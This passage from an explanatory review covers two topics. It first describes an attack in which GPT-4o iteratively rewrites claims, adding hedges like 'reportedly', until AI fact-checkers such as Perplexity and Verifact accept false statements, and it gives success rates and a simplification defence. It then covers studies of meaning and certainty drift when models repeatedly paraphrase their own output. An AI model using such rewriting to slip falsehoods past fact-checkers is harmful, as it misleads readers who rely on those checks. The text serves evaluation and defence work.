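2. A program checks the rewrite's meaning and fluency and sends it to the fact-checker.
3. The attack stops if the rewrite passes the checks and gets the wrong verdict. Otherwise, a second language model reads the earlier attempts with their results and writes new instructions.

The rewriting model always starts from the original claim, and the checks compare each rewrite with that original. The attack accumulates advice about how to rewrite the claim from round to round, but it doesn't build one rewrite on top of another. A single rewrite can still change the claim's meaning.

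Both language models were GPT-4o. The table shows results on a sample of 500 claims. The last column is again an estimate, which assumes that the success rates count only claims the fact-checker first judged correctly. (The published figures fit this. The rate for Perplexity, for example, equals 86 out of the 431 claims it got right.)

| Fact-checker | Accuracy before | Success, best word or letter attack | Success, fixed instructions | Success, revised instructions | Accuracy after |
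|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (web search) | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | about 69% |
| ICL (Google search, Qwen2-VL 72B) | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% | about 50% |
| Verifact (Google search, GPT-4o-mini) | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% | about 49% |
| ClaimBuster (keyword matching) | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | about 2% |

ClaimBuster often failed to find evidence for a reworded claim and reported that it had too little information. Bethany and colleagues counted this as a wrong answer, so ClaimBuster's result is less dramatic than it looks.

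The word and letter attacks failed almost completely against the other three fact-checkers, but they were at a disadvantage. They needed confidence scores, so they searched against a RoBERTa classifier without ever querying the fact-checker itself. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that rewriting must explain most of the gap, because even the version with fixed instructions did far better. However, that version also queried the real fact-checker, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from rewriting and how much from the queries. A label-only word attack could have used the same queries and would have been a fairer comparison.

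There is also evidence that small edits can still work against language models. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) includes a comparison attack that replaces 10% of a claim's words with synonyms, and cites earlier work in which simple edits of this kind caused fact-checkers built on language models to fail.

Random variation may account for part of the success of rewriting. A fact-checker that gave a wrong verdict 2% of the time would err at least once in ten tries on 18% of claims, close to the 20.0% for Perplexity. Bethany and colleagues note that the published confidence intervals leave out this randomness. Repeated tries are less likely to explain the benefit of revising the instructions, because the version with fixed instructions had the same number of tries. That benefit was largest against ICL, at 10 percentage points.

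The full attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success within four rounds, and Bethany and colleagues estimate that going beyond ten rounds would add less than 2 points.

### Whether the rewritten claims keep their meaning

A successful rewrite had to pass four checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A cosine similarity of at least 0.61 with the original |
| BERTScore, which matches up the word vectors of the two texts | At least 0.77 |
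| GPT-4o | The central assertion hasn't changed |
| GPT-4o-mini | The text is grammatical and reads naturally |

Three people judged 200 pairs of claims to set the two numerical thresholds. Their agreement about meaning was 0.61 on a version of kappa for several raters. But those pairs weren't outputs of the attack, and Bethany and colleagues leave human judgement of the outputs to future work. GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites that it checked.

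The original claims averaged 103 characters, and turning one into a successful rewrite took an average of 70 to 86 single-character edits, depending on the fact-checker. The rewrites were 28% to 54% longer and much harder to read, and they contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially".

Adding a hedge can change the correct verdict on a claim, although Bethany and colleagues describe these patterns as changes of style. Suppose a senator voted for a bill, but a newspaper reported the opposite. "The senator voted against the bill" is false, but "The senator reportedly voted against the bill" is arguably true, so a fact-checker that accepts the second sentence hasn't clearly made a mistake. About 85% of the claims in the full dataset are false, so most attacks try to get a false claim accepted, and an added hedge helps most in those attacks.

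As a defence, the same team had GPT-4o simplify each claim before it went to the fact-checker, with instructions to preserve the meaning and remove ambiguous qualifiers. The attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL, from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact, and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity. The simplifier could also cause errors by removing a qualifier that a claim needs to be accurate. The published comparison covers only attacked claims.

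### Drift when a model paraphrases its own output

Meaning can drift further when each rewrite starts from the previous one, which is repeated substitution applied to a whole text. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 paraphrase 100 human-written texts ten times in a row. They used a sentence encoder to measure the cosine distance between each version and the original.

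The last column shows how far the text would have moved if every round had moved it as far as the first did. These values come from the earlier calculation for steps in unrelated directions.

| Round | Distance from the original | Added by the round | Distance with equal, unrelated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.014 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.232 |
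| 5 | 0.118 | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.484 |

Drift slowed sharply over the ten rounds. Nearly half of the total came from the first paraphrase, and rounds 6 to 10 together added less than round 2 did. The texts were still drifting at the end, but very slowly.

The distances between successive paraphrases are less clear. Zha and colleagues report distances that rise from 0.048 at round 2 to 0.083 at round 6 and 0.100 at round 10. They describe these as distances between consecutive rounds when explaining their method, but as distances from the first paraphrase in the table's caption. The caption is probably right, because steps that kept growing would be hard to reconcile with such slow movement away from the original. If so, drift from the first paraphrase also slowed, and the size of each later step is unknown.

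Longer chains suggest why the drift slows. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing with several models, including GPT-4o, and found that the texts tended to settle into a cycle of two. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. They measured this as

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{t=3}^{n} \bigl[\,1 - d(x_t, x_{t-2})\,\bigr],$$

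where $x_t$ is the text after round $t$, $n$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a $\tau$ of 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

One of their texts is about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The original describes it as preventing 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o-mini's version had "dominating the minority" after seven rounds, "overpowering the minority" after eight, and "dominating the minority" again after nine. Other phrases alternated too, such as "safeguard" and "protection".

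After the first round, the models mostly replaced words and phrases with synonyms, as a word-substitution attack does, but they chose the synonyms differently. A paraphrasing model favours probable wording, so if it replaces "safeguard" with "protection" in one round, it may well change it back in the next. An attacker who keeps whatever lowers the target's confidence has a reason to keep changing the text in the same direction. The levelling off in ordinary paraphrasing therefore doesn't show that a chain of substitutions guided by the target's confidence would also level off.

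Wang and colleagues carried forward the likeliest of ten paraphrases in each round, which itself favoured probable wording. Choosing less likely ones weakened the cycle but lost more of the meaning. The cycle survived when they alternated between models, varied the prompt or raised the randomness. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered $\tau$ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while changing the order of words lowered it to 0.62. When they asked for a paraphrase that differed from both of the last two versions, the text settled into a cycle of three versions.

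### Where drift continues

A sentence encoder measures overall similarity, so it can miss a steady change in one part of the meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks one such part, the certainty a text expresses. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

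Five models, including gpt-5.4-nano, a small model from 2026, paraphrased their own output for five rounds, starting from 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A larger model, gpt-5.4-mini, compared each version with the original and judged which expressed more certainty. Its judgements matched the average of human raters better than a typical individual rater's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34.

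For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, as in PADBen, but the radiology sentences kept changing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share that became more certain rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first round and the fifth. The share that became less certain stayed roughly flat.

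The drift is towards certainty because a model can drop "possibly" in any round but seldom puts it back. Even so, it grew more slowly than independent steps would suggest, possibly in part because Belem and colleagues chose only half of the radiology sentences for containing a hedge, so many of the others had little hedging to lose. If every round strengthened 20% of the sentences that were still unchanged, 67% would be more certain after five rounds. The radiology text still used hedging words about three times as often as the scientific findings (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), which may explain why its drift lasted longer, though the experiment didn't test this.

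Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. In a single paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29.1% for the smaller Haiku. gpt-5.4 changed 19.0%, more than the 11.1% changed by the smaller gpt-5.4-mini. The larger models paraphrased each sentence only once, so it's unknown whether their changes would also build up with repeated paraphrasing.

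*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied chains of translation and also found that distortion built up as a model processed its own output. Distortion grew faster with more languages and more models, while controlling the randomness and giving the model stricter instructions reduced it. Neither remedy worked as well at preserving the text's level of certainty. When Belem and colleagues switched off the randomness, certainty changed more often, and most of the extra changes made the text more certain. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty lowered the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%.
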